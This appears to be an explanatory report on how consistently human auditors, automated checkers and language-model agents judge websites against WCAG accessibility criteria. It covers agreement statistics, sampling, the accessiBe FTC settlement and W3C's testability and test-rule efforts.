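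According to the summary of Vigo and colleagues' paper, the checkers behaved most alike on the least accessible websites, where common and obvious violations made up most of the findings, and diverged on the better websites, where the remaining violations were subtler. Sites whose owners are seeking a certificate are likely to be among the better ones, so the choice of checker probably matters most for them.

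People find many more accessibility issues than automated checkers do. In *Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews*, Roselli (2023) reviewed a page by hand and found about seven and a half times as many issues as the best free checker, across three times as many WCAG criteria. But Roselli worked alone and admitted he may have been "overzealous", so part of the gap could be due to one auditor's strictness.

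### Language models as auditors

A language model that can interpret images could detect that "staircase" is the wrong description of a ramp. Van de Hoef and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 with encouraging early results. López-Gil and Pereira reported an 87% detection rate across test cases for three criteria, including text alternatives and link purpose. Hinderks and colleagues reported that GPT-4o found 88% of planted violations, compared with 24% for Lighthouse, a conventional checker.

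Later tests of language models were less favourable. Van de Hoef and colleagues' own tool located 58–60% of the faulty code that earlier manual audits had identified, but it assigned the correct criterion in only about 20% of cases. Zhong and colleagues tested López-Gil and Pereira's method and two others on 682 small test cases for ten criteria, many of which can only be judged by operating the page. Even with newer models than the original studies used, the three methods found only about 30–50% of the violations. For one method, the share of false reports varied by 26.5 percentage points depending on the language model it used. Two auditors using the same AI checker could therefore get noticeably different reports if it ran on different models.

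Agreement between a language model and a conventional checker can also be close to chance. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) compared an AI agent with axe-core, the engine behind axe. The agent detected syntax violations in 91% of cases and axe-core in 45%, and they agreed in 48%. If agreement means giving the same answer, two independent raters with those detection rates would agree 46% of the time (0.91 × 0.45 + 0.09 × 0.55). For layout violations, the reported agreement was 50%, compared with 49% expected by chance.

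### Browser agents

A browser agent is a language model that can operate a web browser. It presses keys, opens menus, takes screenshots and decides what to try next. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and called for better benchmarks. Several new benchmarks appeared later that year.

Zhong and colleagues built an agent called InterA11y, with 46 tools for inspecting and operating a page and 35 written instructions that break the ten criteria into smaller questions. They tested it on 197 elements from 54 real web pages. It found 79% of the violations with a correctness of 93%, and its sensitivity stayed between 77% and 84% across four language models. The best of the earlier language-model methods found 44%. General-purpose browser agents found at most 36%, even with the same instructions.

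The human reviewers in that study also agreed well. One outside expert and one author of the paper rated each element, and their ratings differed on only 14 of 211 elements. But the reviewers saw one highlighted element and one criterion at a time, so they could not overlook anything. Using authors as raters may also have favoured the way their own system applies the criteria.

In *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's ability to find violations depends on being told where to look. They used 121 violations that human reviewers had confirmed in four web applications, such as a sidebar's collapse button that keyboard users could not operate. The easiest version of the task named both the button and the check, the next named only the check, and the hardest gave only a broad category such as "keyboard". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found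 85% of the keyboard violations in the easiest version, 46% in the next and 30% in the hardest. For keyboard-focus violations, its score fell from 81% to 10%.

A real auditor gets no such hints and has to report every violation. When Chen and colleagues asked for a full list of violations under a named check, the best model found 61% of the link violations but only 17% of the focus violations. False alarms were a smaller problem when the prompt named the element. GPT-5.5 correctly reported no issue on 89–100% of the elements that reviewers had repaired, depending on the category. Chen and colleagues tested older models than the GPT-6 model that Zhong and colleagues used, so newer agents may well do better.

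### Agreement with professional audits

Mishra and colleagues' comparison comes closest to an ordinary audit because it uses expert reports on whole websites as its standard. The published counts for its 250 page-and-criterion combinations are enough to calculate raw agreement and Cohen's kappa.

| Method | Reported violations found (of 78) | Findings absent from the reports | Raw agreement | Kappa |
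|---|---|---|---|---|
| axe-core | 28 | 3 | 79% | 0.41 |
| Language model with a screenshot and page structure | 52 | 33 | 76% | 0.46 |
| Browser agents, one for each criterion | 67 | 53 | 74% | 0.48 |

Raw agreement with the experts ranks the methods in the wrong order for anyone who wants to find violations. Axe-core ranks first even though it missed nearly two-thirds of the violations, because reporting nothing was usually correct. Software that never reported anything would have agreed with the experts 69% of the time.

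Axe-core's score is also somewhat inflated because the experts used axe for some of their findings. Without those findings, its sensitivity falls from 36% to 28%. The agents' score may be too low, because Mishra and colleagues marked 27 of the agents' 53 extra findings as possible discoveries. If all 27 were real, correctness would rise from 56% to 78%, but nobody has checked them independently.

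Unlike rule-based checkers, agents do not always repeat their own results. Two runs with GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict in 241 of the 250 cases (96%). Human auditors agree with each other far less often, but the two runs are not independent because they share the model's errors, much as the novices who had attended the same lectures may have shared misunderstandings. The same caution applies when language models audit other AI systems.

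### Whether AI auditors can handle the criteria that need judgement

The answer appears to be mostly yes for text alternatives and link purpose. InterA11y achieved almost perfect sensitivity on both, but the students in Brajnik and colleagues' 2016 experiment had split almost evenly on link purpose. In Mishra and colleagues' data, axe-core found one of the eight reported violations of criterion 1.1.1, while the agents found six.

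Criteria that require operating the page have been harder to check automatically. InterA11y found 53% of the violations involving keyboard use and focus, and half of those involving cues and feedback, such as error messages. Mishra and colleagues' agents did better on the two criteria about keyboard access, finding nine of ten violations where axe-core found none. But none of the agents covered visible focus, consistent navigation or error identification, three of the six criteria that Brajnik and colleagues singled out because the students judged them inaccurately.

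Benchmarks are also a poor test of borderline cases, because their makers need a single right answer for each item. Chen and colleagues kept a case only if both reviewers agreed on it, after discussion if necessary. Zhong and colleagues, building a set of small test cases, discarded 52 of 511 AI-generated examples because at least one reviewer rejected them. High scores on such material show that a model can match people where people agree, but not how it would judge a text alternative that half of all experts would pass, since neither answer could be marked wrong.

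### The accessiBe case

accessiBe sold its plug-in, accessWidget, as a way to achieve conformance without any human audit. The plug-in changes how a page appears to visitors without permanently altering the site's code. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accessiBe claimed that installing one line of code immediately made a site compliant with 30% of WCAG's requirements, and that AI would take care of the other 70% within 48 hours. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement from the FTC's complaint that offered this for $490 a year. JD Supra's *FTC Targets Accessibility Overlays* reports that accessiBe also said a new scan every 24 hours "ensures compliance" when a site's content changes.

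The FTC alleged in its complaint that accessWidget had sometimes failed to make menus, headings, tables, images and recordings comply with WCAG. The daily scans might not have revealed these failures, because software that cannot recognise a violation will miss it however often it scans. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had disguised paid articles as independent reviews, so customers looking for a second opinion might have found only advertising.

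The FTC announced a proposed settlement with accessiBe in January 2025 and made it final that April. The order requires accessiBe to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant, or keep it compliant, "unless it has the evidence to support such claims".

No court ruled on the allegations. accessiBe said that it disagreed with them and had settled to avoid a lengthy legal process. It told the news site PYMNTS that the FTC had relied on "flawed testing methodologies and outdated information". A site owner is still responsible for an inaccessible site whatever the software's maker has promised, and Fredrikson reports that scores of companies using accessiBe have faced lawsuits over their websites' accessibility.

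## How errors on single criteria add up to a wrong certificate

Auditors rate one criterion at a time, but a client usually wants a single verdict on whether the site conforms. Under W3C's rule, a site does not conform if one page fails one criterion, unless the owner provides an accessible alternate version with the same information. A small error rate on each criterion can therefore produce a large error rate in verdicts. But auditors who disagree on many criteria may still reach the same verdict. In Brajnik and colleagues' 2016 experiment, all 20 students rated their page as failing criterion 1.1.1, a level A criterion, so they would all have reached the same verdict on conformance even though they got about four ratings in ten wrong.

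### False fails on a conforming site

Suppose a site meets every criterion, and an auditor wrongly fails each one with probability f, the false-fail rate. The auditor rates one criterion correctly with probability 1 − f, and two with probability (1 − f)². To pass the site, the auditor has to get through all n criteria without a single false fail:

P = (1 − f)ⁿ

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake on one criterion doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. WCAG 2.0 has 38 criteria at levels A and AA. If a site meets all of them, an auditor with a false-fail rate of 2% passes it with probability P = 0.98³⁸, or 46%. Two such auditors who work separately reach the same verdict with probability P² + (1 − P)², the chance that both pass the site plus the chance that both fail it.

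| False-fail rate | One auditor passes the site | Two auditors reach the same verdict | Both wrongly fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68% | 57% | 10% |
| 2% | 46% | 50% | 29% |
| 5% | 14% | 76% | 74% |

The least accurate auditors agree most often, because at a false-fail rate of 5% both usually fail the site wrongly. A client who paid for a second audit as a check would see the same verdict three times out of four and might take it as confirmation. Cohen's kappa would be a better guide. It would be about zero in all three rows across a set of conforming sites, because the auditors agree only as often as chance predicts.

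To pass 90% of conforming sites, an auditor could make only one false fail in about 360 ratings. Rates in the experiments were far higher. The students in the 2016 experiment wrongly reported a violation in 93 (21%) of the 450 ratings where there was none. The published figures for the experts in the 2010 experiment imply a rate of around 8% if a third of the criteria were truly violated. But those pages were complex and faulty, and auditors may well make fewer false fails on a clean site.

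The number of criteria open to a false fail also matters. An auditor is unlikely to fail a site on captions if the site has no video. If only 20 of the 38 criteria are open to a false fail, the auditor with a 2% rate passes the site 67% of the time. WCAG 2.2 has 55 criteria at levels A and AA, and if all were open to a false fail, the figure would drop to 33%.

Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across criteria. If four criteria each had a false-fail rate of 19% and the other 34 had none, the average would still be 2%, and the auditor would pass a conforming site 43% of the time. Fixing those four criteria would then eliminate every wrong verdict on such sites.

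### Missed violations

A site with k true violations should fail, but an auditor with sensitivity s misses all of them with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The novices in the 2012 experiment had a sensitivity of 55%, so they would miss a single violation 45% of the time and all three of three violations 9% of the time. At the experts' 2010 sensitivity of 68%, the figures would be 32% and 3%.

Passing the site also requires no false fails on the other criteria, so the full formula multiplies the two parts:

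P = (1 − s)ᵏ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With a sensitivity of 55%, a false-fail rate of 1% and 38 criteria, it gives these results:

| True violations | One auditor passes the site | Two auditors reach the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 57% |
| 1 | 31% | 57% |
| 2 | 14% | 76% |
| 3 | 6% | 88% |
| 5 | 1% | 97% |

Auditors' verdicts are least stable on sites with no violations or only one. When a site has five, auditors nearly always agree, correctly, that it fails, even if each has found a different two or three. Owners usually repair their sites before applying for a certificate, so the sites that auditors see tend to have few violations or none.

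When a site has one violation, an auditor overlooks it 45% of the time but passes the site only 31% of the time, because some auditors who overlook it fail the site for a problem that doesn't exist. Their verdict is correct, but an owner who followed their report would try to repair the wrong thing.

The share of certificates that are wrong depends on which sites apply. Suppose that of 100 sites that apply, 20 conform, 40 have one violation and 40 have three. By the figures in the table, about 29 would get a certificate, and 14 of those would conform. More than half of the certificates would be wrong, even though the auditors would reject 65 of the 80 faulty sites, or 81%.

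### When errors are not independent

Some auditors are stricter than others, so false fails cluster in the strict auditors' reports. Suppose half of all auditors never make a false fail and the other half wrongly fail 4% of the criteria a site meets. The average rate is still 2%, but the lenient half always pass a conforming site, while the strict half pass it only 21% of the time. Overall, the site passes 61% of the time instead of 46%, and the result depends largely on which auditor the owner hires.

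Missed violations can cluster too. If a site's three violations all affect keyboard users, an auditor who tests only with a mouse will miss all three. In the extreme case where an auditor finds either all of them or none, the chance of a wrong pass is 45%, compared with 9% if the errors were independent.

Errors shared between auditors raise agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. If two auditors with a false-fail rate of 2% on each criterion made exactly the same mistakes, they would always agree but would still wrongly fail a conforming site 54% of the time.

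When Brajnik and colleagues combined the reports of two novices who had worked separately, sensitivity rose from 55% to 78%. If their misses had been fully independent, it would have risen to 1 − 0.45², or 80%, so these novices' misses were close to independent. However, the study used the experts' most common ratings as the answer key, so the comparison leaves out violations that nearly everyone overlooks, and auditors are most likely to share those misses.

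### Choosing the pages

On a large site, an auditor can also reach a wrong verdict by sampling the wrong pages. W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0*, which became final in July 2026, tells auditors to include in the structured part of their sample the pages most visitors see, such as the home and login pages, and pages from the site's essential functions. The sample also has to cover each type of page and each technology the site relies on. If a page belongs to a process, the auditor adds the rest of that process, including important detours such as entering a new delivery address during a purchase.

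This approach works well for faults in a template, because a fault that appears on a thousand pages also appears on the one in the sample, but less well for faults that individual authors introduce. The random pages are meant to show whether the structured sample missed something, but there are few of them. If 5% of a site's pages contain a problem that the structured sample lacks, eight random pages will miss it 66% of the time. An auditor would need 59 random pages for a 95% chance of including at least one page with the problem.

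In *Optimising the Website Accessibility Conformance Evaluation Methodology*, Hambley, Yesilada and colleagues (2022) criticised the previous version of the methodology because auditors pick most pages by their own judgement. They proposed a more statistical procedure.

Even auditors who never misjudge a page would sometimes disagree because they sample different pages. Suppose two auditors each draw 15 pages at random from a large site where 5% of pages contain a violation. Each has a 54% chance of drawing at least one of them, so the two reach the same verdict only about half the time. The consultancy TPGi, in *Selecting Representative Pages*, gives 10–15 pages as typical for small and medium-sized sites and 25–50 for larger ones. Velleman and van der Geest, in *Page Sample Size in Web Accessibility Testing*, noted that countries and organisations differ in how they sample and how many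 pages they test.

In *Effects of sampling methods on web accessibility evaluations*, Brajnik, Mulas and Pitton (2007) measured the effect of sampling separately from human error. They ran an automated checker on 1,000 pages from each of 32 sites, then compared the full results with those from samples of 1 to 100 pages, drawn by 13 methods. Larger samples were generally more accurate, but very small ones sometimes did well, probably because when almost every page of a site fails, even one page will usually give the right verdict. In other cases, the choice of pages can matter a great deal. On a W3C mailing list, Conway quoted a 2008 paper by Brajnik that put the inaccuracy at up to 38% when auditors judge conformance from standard pages such as the home page, contact page and site map.

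W3C allows a conformance claim for a whole site only if someone has evaluated every page or the site's production process ensures that every page conforms. If an audit covers only a sample of pages and every sampled page meets the target, the owner may instead publish an evaluation statement that gives the date, level and scope. W3C's methodology does not permit a certificate stating that "this website conforms" based only on 15 pages.

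### Sites that change after the audit

Even a correct verdict on every page can soon be out of date. Suppose a site that fully conforms adds 20 pages a day, each with a 1% chance of containing a violation. The chance that the whole site still conforms is 82% after one day and 24% after a week. W3C's 2020 draft on the challenges of conformance testing describes some sites with hundreds or thousands of page updates per second. Pages may also vary with the visitor's location, preferences and browser, so an auditor cannot check every version.

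To account for change, W3C requires conformance claims to carry a date. If a page includes outside content, such as comments or advertisements, its owner can still claim conformance by monitoring the page and repairing or removing faulty content within two business days. This slightly relaxes the all-or-nothing rule, because a page can briefly contain violations without losing its status. For repeat audits, W3C suggests keeping about half of the sampled pages to compare results over time and replacing the rest to widen coverage.

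Changes to a site also make it harder to measure how reliable audits are. If one auditor passes a site in March and another fails it in April, both may be right. W3C advises auditors to keep copies of the pages they tested and a record of the software they used, which would help settle such a dispute, but this is optional.

### Tolerances, scores and repairs

The W3C task force that wrote the first version of the methodology debated in January 2012 whether to tolerate a few failures. Velleman (2012) pointed out that a single image without a text alternative, out of a million, could fail an entire website. In the discussion that Abou-Zahra (2012) summarised, Garrison replied that inspectors in Britain's annual car inspection have no qualms about failing a car. Fischer objected that task force members had agreed that the fully conformant site "does not really exist". The task force nevertheless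 settled on zero tolerance within the sample, partly because its job was to test conformance to WCAG, not redefine it.

The all-or-nothing rule is clear and avoids arguments over how many barriers are acceptable. A single barrier can stop a disabled person from completing a purchase. But under this rule, one doubtful rating can decide the verdict, and a site with one trivial fault gets the same result as an unusable one.

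A tolerance makes false fails less damaging. If a certifier accepts up to two reported failures, an auditor with a false-fail rate of 2% passes a conforming site 96% of the time, up from 46% with no tolerance. But the chance of passing a site with three true violations also rises, from 4% to 57%, assuming a sensitivity of 55%. Two auditors would agree on that site only about half the time, so a tolerance changes which sites auditors disagree on but doesn't eliminate the disagreement. A simple count also ignores severity. A certifier could refuse any tolerance for the four criteria that W3C applies to all content because failing them can block use of the whole page. One of these criteria prohibits trapping keyboard users in part of a page.

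Probiesch, another member of the task force, warned against calling such a tolerance an "error margin". A tolerance permits violations the auditor has found, while a margin of error describes uncertainty about pages the auditor has not seen, so a certifier could need both.

Scores avoid the sudden jump from pass to fail. If the score is the share of 38 criteria met, one false fail lowers it by 2.6 percentage points. Scores also show progress over time, and some schemes, such as the German test with its five-point scale, grade each criterion as well. But W3C warns that aggregated scores can be misleading and knows of no single metric that is reliable, accurate and practical enough. A site can score 97% even if blind customers cannot use its checkout. Once a buyer or regulator sets a minimum score, a single error can again decide whether a site near that minimum passes. In its draft of WCAG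 3, W3C plans a base level of conformance that does not use every requirement.

The remaining option is to let the owner repair faults before the certifier decides. TPGi does this, then rechecks the original pages along with a random sample. W3C did something similar in 2008, when it needed at least ten conforming websites to show that WCAG 2.0 was workable. According to W3C's *WCAG 2.0 Implementation Report*, nearly all the sites it tested had errors, mostly oversights, that needed fixing first. At least two evaluators rated each criterion of interest, and those who differed discussed their ratings until they agreed. W3C kept the raw data confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often the evaluators initially disagreed.

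Repair helps users directly, and it gives the owner a chance to challenge false fails. It does little about missed violations, because nobody disputes or repairs a fault that is not in the report. If a site has ten violations and the auditor's sensitivity is 55%, four or five remain after the first round of repairs. The same auditor may well overlook them again, in which case the site gets its certificate. A second auditor with independent errors would reduce the number to about two. For a 90% chance of finding all ten, the owner would need six independent auditors, and more if some of the violations are especially hard to spot.

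## Writing criteria and test rules so that auditors agree

Writing a criterion that two auditors would read the same way costs far less than hiring six auditors. W3C has been trying to write such criteria since 2000, when it set out to replace the vaguer requirements of WCAG 1.0. It later published test rules for parts of its criteria, and it is now drafting WCAG 3 with both clearer criteria and test rules in mind. These efforts were meant to make audits more consistent, but the evidence that they did varies a great deal.

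### Where the 80% threshold came from

WCAG 1.0 told web authors to use clear and simple language, but people interpreted this checkpoint differently and did not know how to comply with it. Gian Sampson-Wild, who joined W3C's working group on the guidelines in 2000, recounts in the *A List Apart* article "Testability Costs Too Much" (2007) how complaints about such checkpoints led the group to require testability.

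A working document of February 2003 defined a technique as testable if a known algorithm could check it with complete reliability, or if the group believed that four out of five "knowledgeable human evaluators", or more, would reach the same result. The group did not have to confirm this belief by recruiting evaluators and counting their answers. In spring 2004 it extended the testability requirement to every success criterion.

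A year later, someone on a working-group call asked whether 80% was an arbitrary number. Slatin (2005), who directed an accessibility institute at the University of Texas, checked the research literature and reported that researchers considered 80% agreement between raters adequate and 85% better. Boland (2005), writing from the US standards agency NIST, added that the figure would be more credible if evaluators worked in isolation so that they could not influence each other. Brajnik and colleagues later tested auditors this way.

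The group defined its target in terms of max-agreement, the share of evaluators who give the most common answer. If that literature meant any-two agreement, the share of pairs who agree, the group's target was easier than the one it cited. For 80% of pairs to agree on a pass-or-fail question, about 89% of evaluators have to give the same answer (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80).

The figure is not in the finished standard. When MacDonald (2013), an accessibility consultant, searched W3C's published documents for it, the closest passage he found said only that people must be able to judge a criterion "with a high level of confidence". Two colleagues replied with their recollections of why the figure had been dropped. Alex Li of Microsoft thought that someone had chosen 80% arbitrarily and that ten evaluators were too few to test it. Arithmetic supports his second point. If 80% of all experts would pass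 a page on a criterion, a random panel of ten would produce at least eight passes only 68% of the time. If 70% would pass it, the panel would still do so 38% of the time.

Gregg Vanderheiden, who had chaired the group, replied that eight out of ten was a ratio and had never meant a panel of ten. He argued that people choose every threshold in science, so this one was no more arbitrary than the usual significance levels. The group dropped the threshold because it was never going to test every new or edited criterion with experts, and it relied instead on its own judgement and public comments. Vanderheiden also recalled the group concluding that ten experts evaluating one page would probably produce ten different evaluations.

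The experiments of 2009 to 2012 therefore held WCAG 2.0 to a standard that its writers had used as a guide and then removed. This wasn't unfair, because W3C still called its criteria testable, and "testable" means little without some level of agreement. MacDonald brought the number up again in 2016, and Lauke (2016) objected that an exact figure implies a proof nobody intends to carry out. Lauke asked whether anyone would really gather ten experts and count the votes when two auditors disagreed.

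### Whether testable wording improved agreement

In Brajnik's 2009 experiment, the same developers rated the same pages against both WCAG 1.0 and WCAG 2.0. According to the online summary, the WCAG 1.0 checkpoints had 1–13% higher reliability and 6–20% higher validity than those from WCAG 2.0.

Brajnik tested only some of the requirements from each version, and a different selection might have narrowed or reversed the gap. WCAG 2.0 was still new, and the raters were beginners, not the knowledgeable evaluators described in the 2003 definition. The experiment therefore can't show that the rewrite made professional audits less consistent, but Brajnik found no sign of the improvement that W3C had expected.

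One reason may be that the group applied its rule unevenly. Three of its members complained that words such as "consistent" and "predictable" were subjective, yet WCAG 2.0 has a guideline requiring pages to work in predictable ways. One criterion under that guideline, on what happens when a user enters data, was among the least reliable in the 2009 experiment. The 2016 students had trouble with another, on consistent navigation.

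Text alternatives were a harder case. Sampson-Wild had worked on a website for people thinking of moving to the Australian state of Victoria. The site showed a photograph under the heading "Business Migrants". Several colleagues wanted to leave the text alternative empty because they thought the picture conveyed nothing. Others suggested "Guys chatting at work". Sampson-Wild recommended "There is a wealth of opportunities for Business Migrants in Victoria", and argued that if specialists disagreed this much, eight out of ten testers would never agree on whether a text conveys the same information as a picture.

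The working group replied that the criterion does not require different people to write the same text. A commenter on WebAIM's *Testability in WCAG 2.0* added that experts who would each write something different may still accept one another's versions as equivalent. The distinction is fair, because an auditor judges text that someone else has written. But when Fischer asked specialists to judge ready-made alternatives for a picture of President Clinton, they still disagreed on many of them.

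A January 2007 entry in the group's public comment tracker stated more frankly that the quality of a text alternative cannot be measured and that the techniques only required some text to be present. Auditors would rarely disagree about a criterion read that way, but a photograph of a ramp labelled "staircase" would meet it. The published criterion asks for text that serves "the equivalent purpose", so auditors still have to use judgement, which leads to disagreement.

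### What the testability requirement left out

The group removed the checkpoint on clear and simple language in April 2004 because it was not testable. Sampson-Wild was the only member to vote against requiring every criterion to be testable. According to the A List Apart article, the group also deleted many other techniques that help people with cognitive disabilities, or moved them to level AAA or to optional advice. Vanderheiden had warned that if every checkpoint needed a test, "life will be difficult in the realm of cognitive accessibility". Sampson-Wild co-signed a formal objection, and the group responded mainly by stating at the front of WCAG 2.0 that the guidelines are not sufficient for people with cognitive disabilities.

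The group had some reason to distrust the language checkpoint, because a requirement on clear language, presumably the same one, was among those with surprisingly low agreement in Brajnik's experiment. Removing such a requirement raises the average agreement across the rest without making auditors more consistent or websites easier to read.

WebAIM, a US organisation that trains and advises on web accessibility, agreed with much of the criticism. It called the 80% figure "totally arbitrary" and saw no practical way to check whether a criterion met it. But it thought abandoning testability would be "a grave mistake", because measurable criteria are easier to write into law and make conformance easier to determine. It recommended reconsidering the 80% level and allowing some untestable criteria, while Sampson-Wild wanted to remove the testability requirement entirely.

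*Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) measured how many of the problems blind people have with websites are covered by WCAG 2.0. In the study, 32 blind people carried out tasks on 16 websites while describing what they were doing, with ten people assigned to each site. They ran into 1,383 problems. The researchers found a WCAG 2.0 criterion that directly addressed the problem in 50.4% of cases.

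Users also had many problems on conforming websites. The researchers audited each site's home page, and only four of the 16 conformed to WCAG 2.0 at any level. These four averaged 63 problems, compared with 94 on the others. The only site at level AAA, the highest, had 51 problems, including six that users rated as catastrophic. The site of the sandwich chain Pret A Manger had 54, although its home page violated 21 criteria. With so few conforming sites, the averages are weak evidence of how much conformance helps. But they show that two auditors could correctly agree that a site conforms without telling a blind customer much about whether it works.

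The testability requirement does not explain the whole gap, because the gap already existed under WCAG 1.0, which had no such requirement. Power and colleagues cite two studies of that version. Its checkpoints covered 55% of users' problems in a British investigation of 100 websites, and 27% in a small study with seven users. Power and colleagues also studied only blind users, while most of the criteria excluded by the testability requirement concerned cognitive disabilities.

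People also disagreed about what an accessibility standard should cover. In WebAIM's *E-mail List Archives* (2012), Andrew Kirkpatrick accepted that the blind participants had met real problems but doubted that all of those problems were accessibility problems that a standard needed to address. A page that confuses everyone may confuse a screen reader user more. Whether that counts against the standard depends on how one separates accessibility from good design.

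### Step-by-step instructions

A criterion can state clearly what it requires and still leave auditors to decide how to check it. The Unified Web Evaluation Methodology, a European procedure for experts, was meant to solve part of this problem by stating when each checkpoint applies and what counts as a pass or a fail. *Measuring and Comparing the Reliability of the Structured Walkthrough Evaluation Method* (Bailey, Pearson and Gkatzidou, 2014) reports that its designers intended it to support reliability, but that nobody had verified that it did, and that it did not describe how to carry out the tests.

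Bailey and colleagues built a tool that gives novices step-by-step instructions for accessibility checks. To check text alternatives, the auditor uses a browser toolbar to replace each image with its text alternative, or with a warning if it has none. The auditor records the missing ones, then checks that each remaining text is concise, accurate and related to the page. If the image is a link, the text should state where it leads, and if the image is decorative, the text should be empty. The tool also explains why the check matters and includes a video of an expert performing it. An auditor who follows these steps is unlikely to overlook an image, but still has to decide whether each text is accurate and which images are decorative.

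In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of a Tool to Support Novice Auditors*, Bailey and Pearson compared this approach with an ordinary WCAG 2.0 review. Over two weeks, 37 students new to accessibility evaluation, divided into four groups, applied both methods to two live websites, using 15 matched checks from each. According to an online summary, agreement was 71% with the step-by-step checks and 65% with WCAG. The students matched expert evaluations 69% of the time with the checks and 52% with WCAG, so the instructions improved correctness more than agreement.

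The gain in agreement looks fragile, and the researchers were testing their own tool. In the 2014 experiment, 28 new students used the step-by-step checks on the websites of two gym chains and reached 65%, the same as the earlier students had reached with WCAG alone. Six professionals reached 76%, though small groups inflate this kind of figure. The websites differed between the experiments, so the lower result doesn't refute the earlier comparison, in which the same students used both methods. But it suggests that the choice of website can matter as much as the instructions.

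### Test rules

Organisations that audit websites usually keep an internal document on how to interpret WCAG, and these documents differ. In W3C's *Session 2*, a recorded presentation from early 2021, Fiers explained that this worried the people behind W3C's test rules because the European Union had begun to track the accessibility of government websites across the continent. If Denmark and the Netherlands interpreted WCAG differently, their figures would not be comparable, and the same website could comply with the law in one country but not in the other.

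The rules are called Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) rules, and each covers a single aspect of a requirement in a specific technology such as HTML. W3C's *About ACT Rules* lists the parts of a rule, and the following table shows them for a simplified rule about images.

| Part | What a simplified image rule would contain |
|---|---|
| Applicability | Any image in an HTML page that assistive technology can detect |
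| Expectation | The image has a text alternative |
| Assumptions | The page has no accessible alternate version that would let it conform anyway |
| Accessibility support | Any browser or screen reader known to handle such images differently |
| Examples | Passed: a photograph with a text alternative. Failed: the same photograph without one. Inapplicable: a page with no images |

An auditor or checker first uses the rule's applicability to find the images, then tests each one against the expectation. The assumptions help explain results that look wrong. For example, if the page had an alternate version, the image would fail the rule but the page could still conform to WCAG.

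Writing a rule forces people to settle questions that would otherwise come up in every audit. Fiers gave the example of an image beside text with the same content. Some experts insist that the image needs a text alternative, and others insist that it must not have one. Once a rule includes this case as an example, auditors who follow the rule will give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

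A rule produces agreement only on what it checks. The rule on text alternatives that Fiers's group had at the time checked only whether an alternative existed, so "staircase" would pass. W3C says that a failed rule means a failed requirement, apart from cases such as alternate versions, but a passed rule means only that the test found no failure of that kind. The rules are also advisory, so an auditor who disagrees with one can appeal to the wording of the criterion, which decides conformance.

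Test rules are hardest to write for the criteria where auditors most need them. The project that Fiers presented aimed to produce 70 rules, with 30 for fully automated testing, 25 for partially automated testing and 15 for manual testing. Kasper Isager, who worked on a checker at the company Siteimprove, explained that even a manual rule's applicability has to be objective and unambiguous, and that this had proved difficult for the more subjective criteria.

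### What "consistent with a rule" means

Makers of accessibility checkers also test their products on the examples and publish the results. A checker should report a failure on every failed example and on none of the passed or inapplicable ones. W3C's *ACT Rules Implementation in Test Tools and Methodologies* then lists the number of rules with which each product is consistent. In August 2026, the nine fully automated checkers on the list were consistent with between five and 33 approved rules each, with a median of 27. Three semi-automated tools, which ask the user questions, were consistent with 29 to 35. The only manual method on the list, the US government's Trusted Tester, was consistent with six.

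Two checkers that W3C counts as consistent can still give different results for the same page. W3C lets an automated checker return "cannot tell" on some of a rule's examples, but not all, so one checker may report a fail where another flags the page for a human check. W3C is stricter about false alarms, which Equal Entry's test showed to be a serious weakness. A checker that fails a single passed or inapplicable example cannot be listed even as partially consistent.

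Fiers went well beyond these results in 2021, saying that differences between organisations using the rules were "far smaller than what they used to be". The presentation included no figures to support this. The published results come from the checkers' makers, and W3C does not verify them. They are also based on public examples, so a maker can adjust a checker until it gives every expected answer. The work is useful and probably removes some disagreements between checkers. But the examples are short pieces of code written to illustrate one point, and a checker that handles all of them may still fail on a real shop or news site.

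Pool's 2023 comparison is weak evidence against the claim. Nine checkers still reported very different numbers of problems on the same pages two years later, but the three with the most unusual counts, WAVE, the Nu Html Checker and HTML CodeSniffer, are not on W3C's list. A fair test would take checkers that adopted the rules and run their old and new versions on stored copies of the same pages. If the rules work as Fiers described, the new versions should disagree with each other on fewer elements than the old ones do. Researchers could easily do this with axe-core, whose code is public. The project may have had suitable material, because its partners validated each other's rule implementations on a fixed set of real pages.

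Testing how the rules affect people would require an experiment like Bailey and Pearson's, in which auditors rate pages with and without the rules. Results for checkers can't show this effect, because a person may skip a step or misread what a rule applies to.

US federal agencies have a similar aid, the ICT (information and communications technology) Testing Baseline. It sets out the minimum tests for whether a website meets the federal accessibility standards under Section 508, which incorporate WCAG 2.0. Agencies can write their own test procedures as long as they cover these tests. A shared minimum should prevent disagreements that arise because one agency never checked something. It would do less to prevent disagreements over what the auditor found. Measuring how much of each kind remains would require different agencies to audit the same sites.

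### WCAG 3

W3C's *Requirements for WCAG 3.0* (2026) lists the aim of "only one possible meaning for each requirement" among its design principles, which it describes as less measurable than its formal requirements. W3C must show that it has met the formal requirements before WCAG 3 can advance towards becoming a standard. But as with the 80% threshold, nobody has to measure whether readers find only one meaning in each WCAG 3 requirement.

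In its explainer for the WCAG 3 draft, W3C (2026) plans to turn the tests into rules in the style of ACT. It divides tests into objective and subjective ones and says that results on its objective examples do not vary between testers. The experiments give reason to doubt this, because the 2016 students split three ways on whether a page declares its language, which is about as objective as a question can be.

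The W3C draft of September 2026, for example, splits the rule on text alternatives into four core requirements: assistive technology can detect informative images, decorative images are hidden from it, text alternatives are available, and these texts convey "the equivalent purpose". This should make it easier for auditors to see where they disagree. Two who differ over the text alternative "red, white, and blue bird" could agree on the first three requirements and argue only about the fourth. But they would have the same argument as under WCAG 2, which also uses the words "equivalent purpose".

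Splitting a criterion can also make the overall verdict less reliable, because each extra requirement gives auditors another chance to fail a site wrongly. If the false-fail rate were 2% for each requirement, auditors would wrongly fail at least one of the four requirements 7.8% of the time. The split does no harm if nearly all the errors occur in the one requirement that calls for judgement. The draft has more requirements than WCAG 2 has criteria, and a site must still meet every core requirement to conform.

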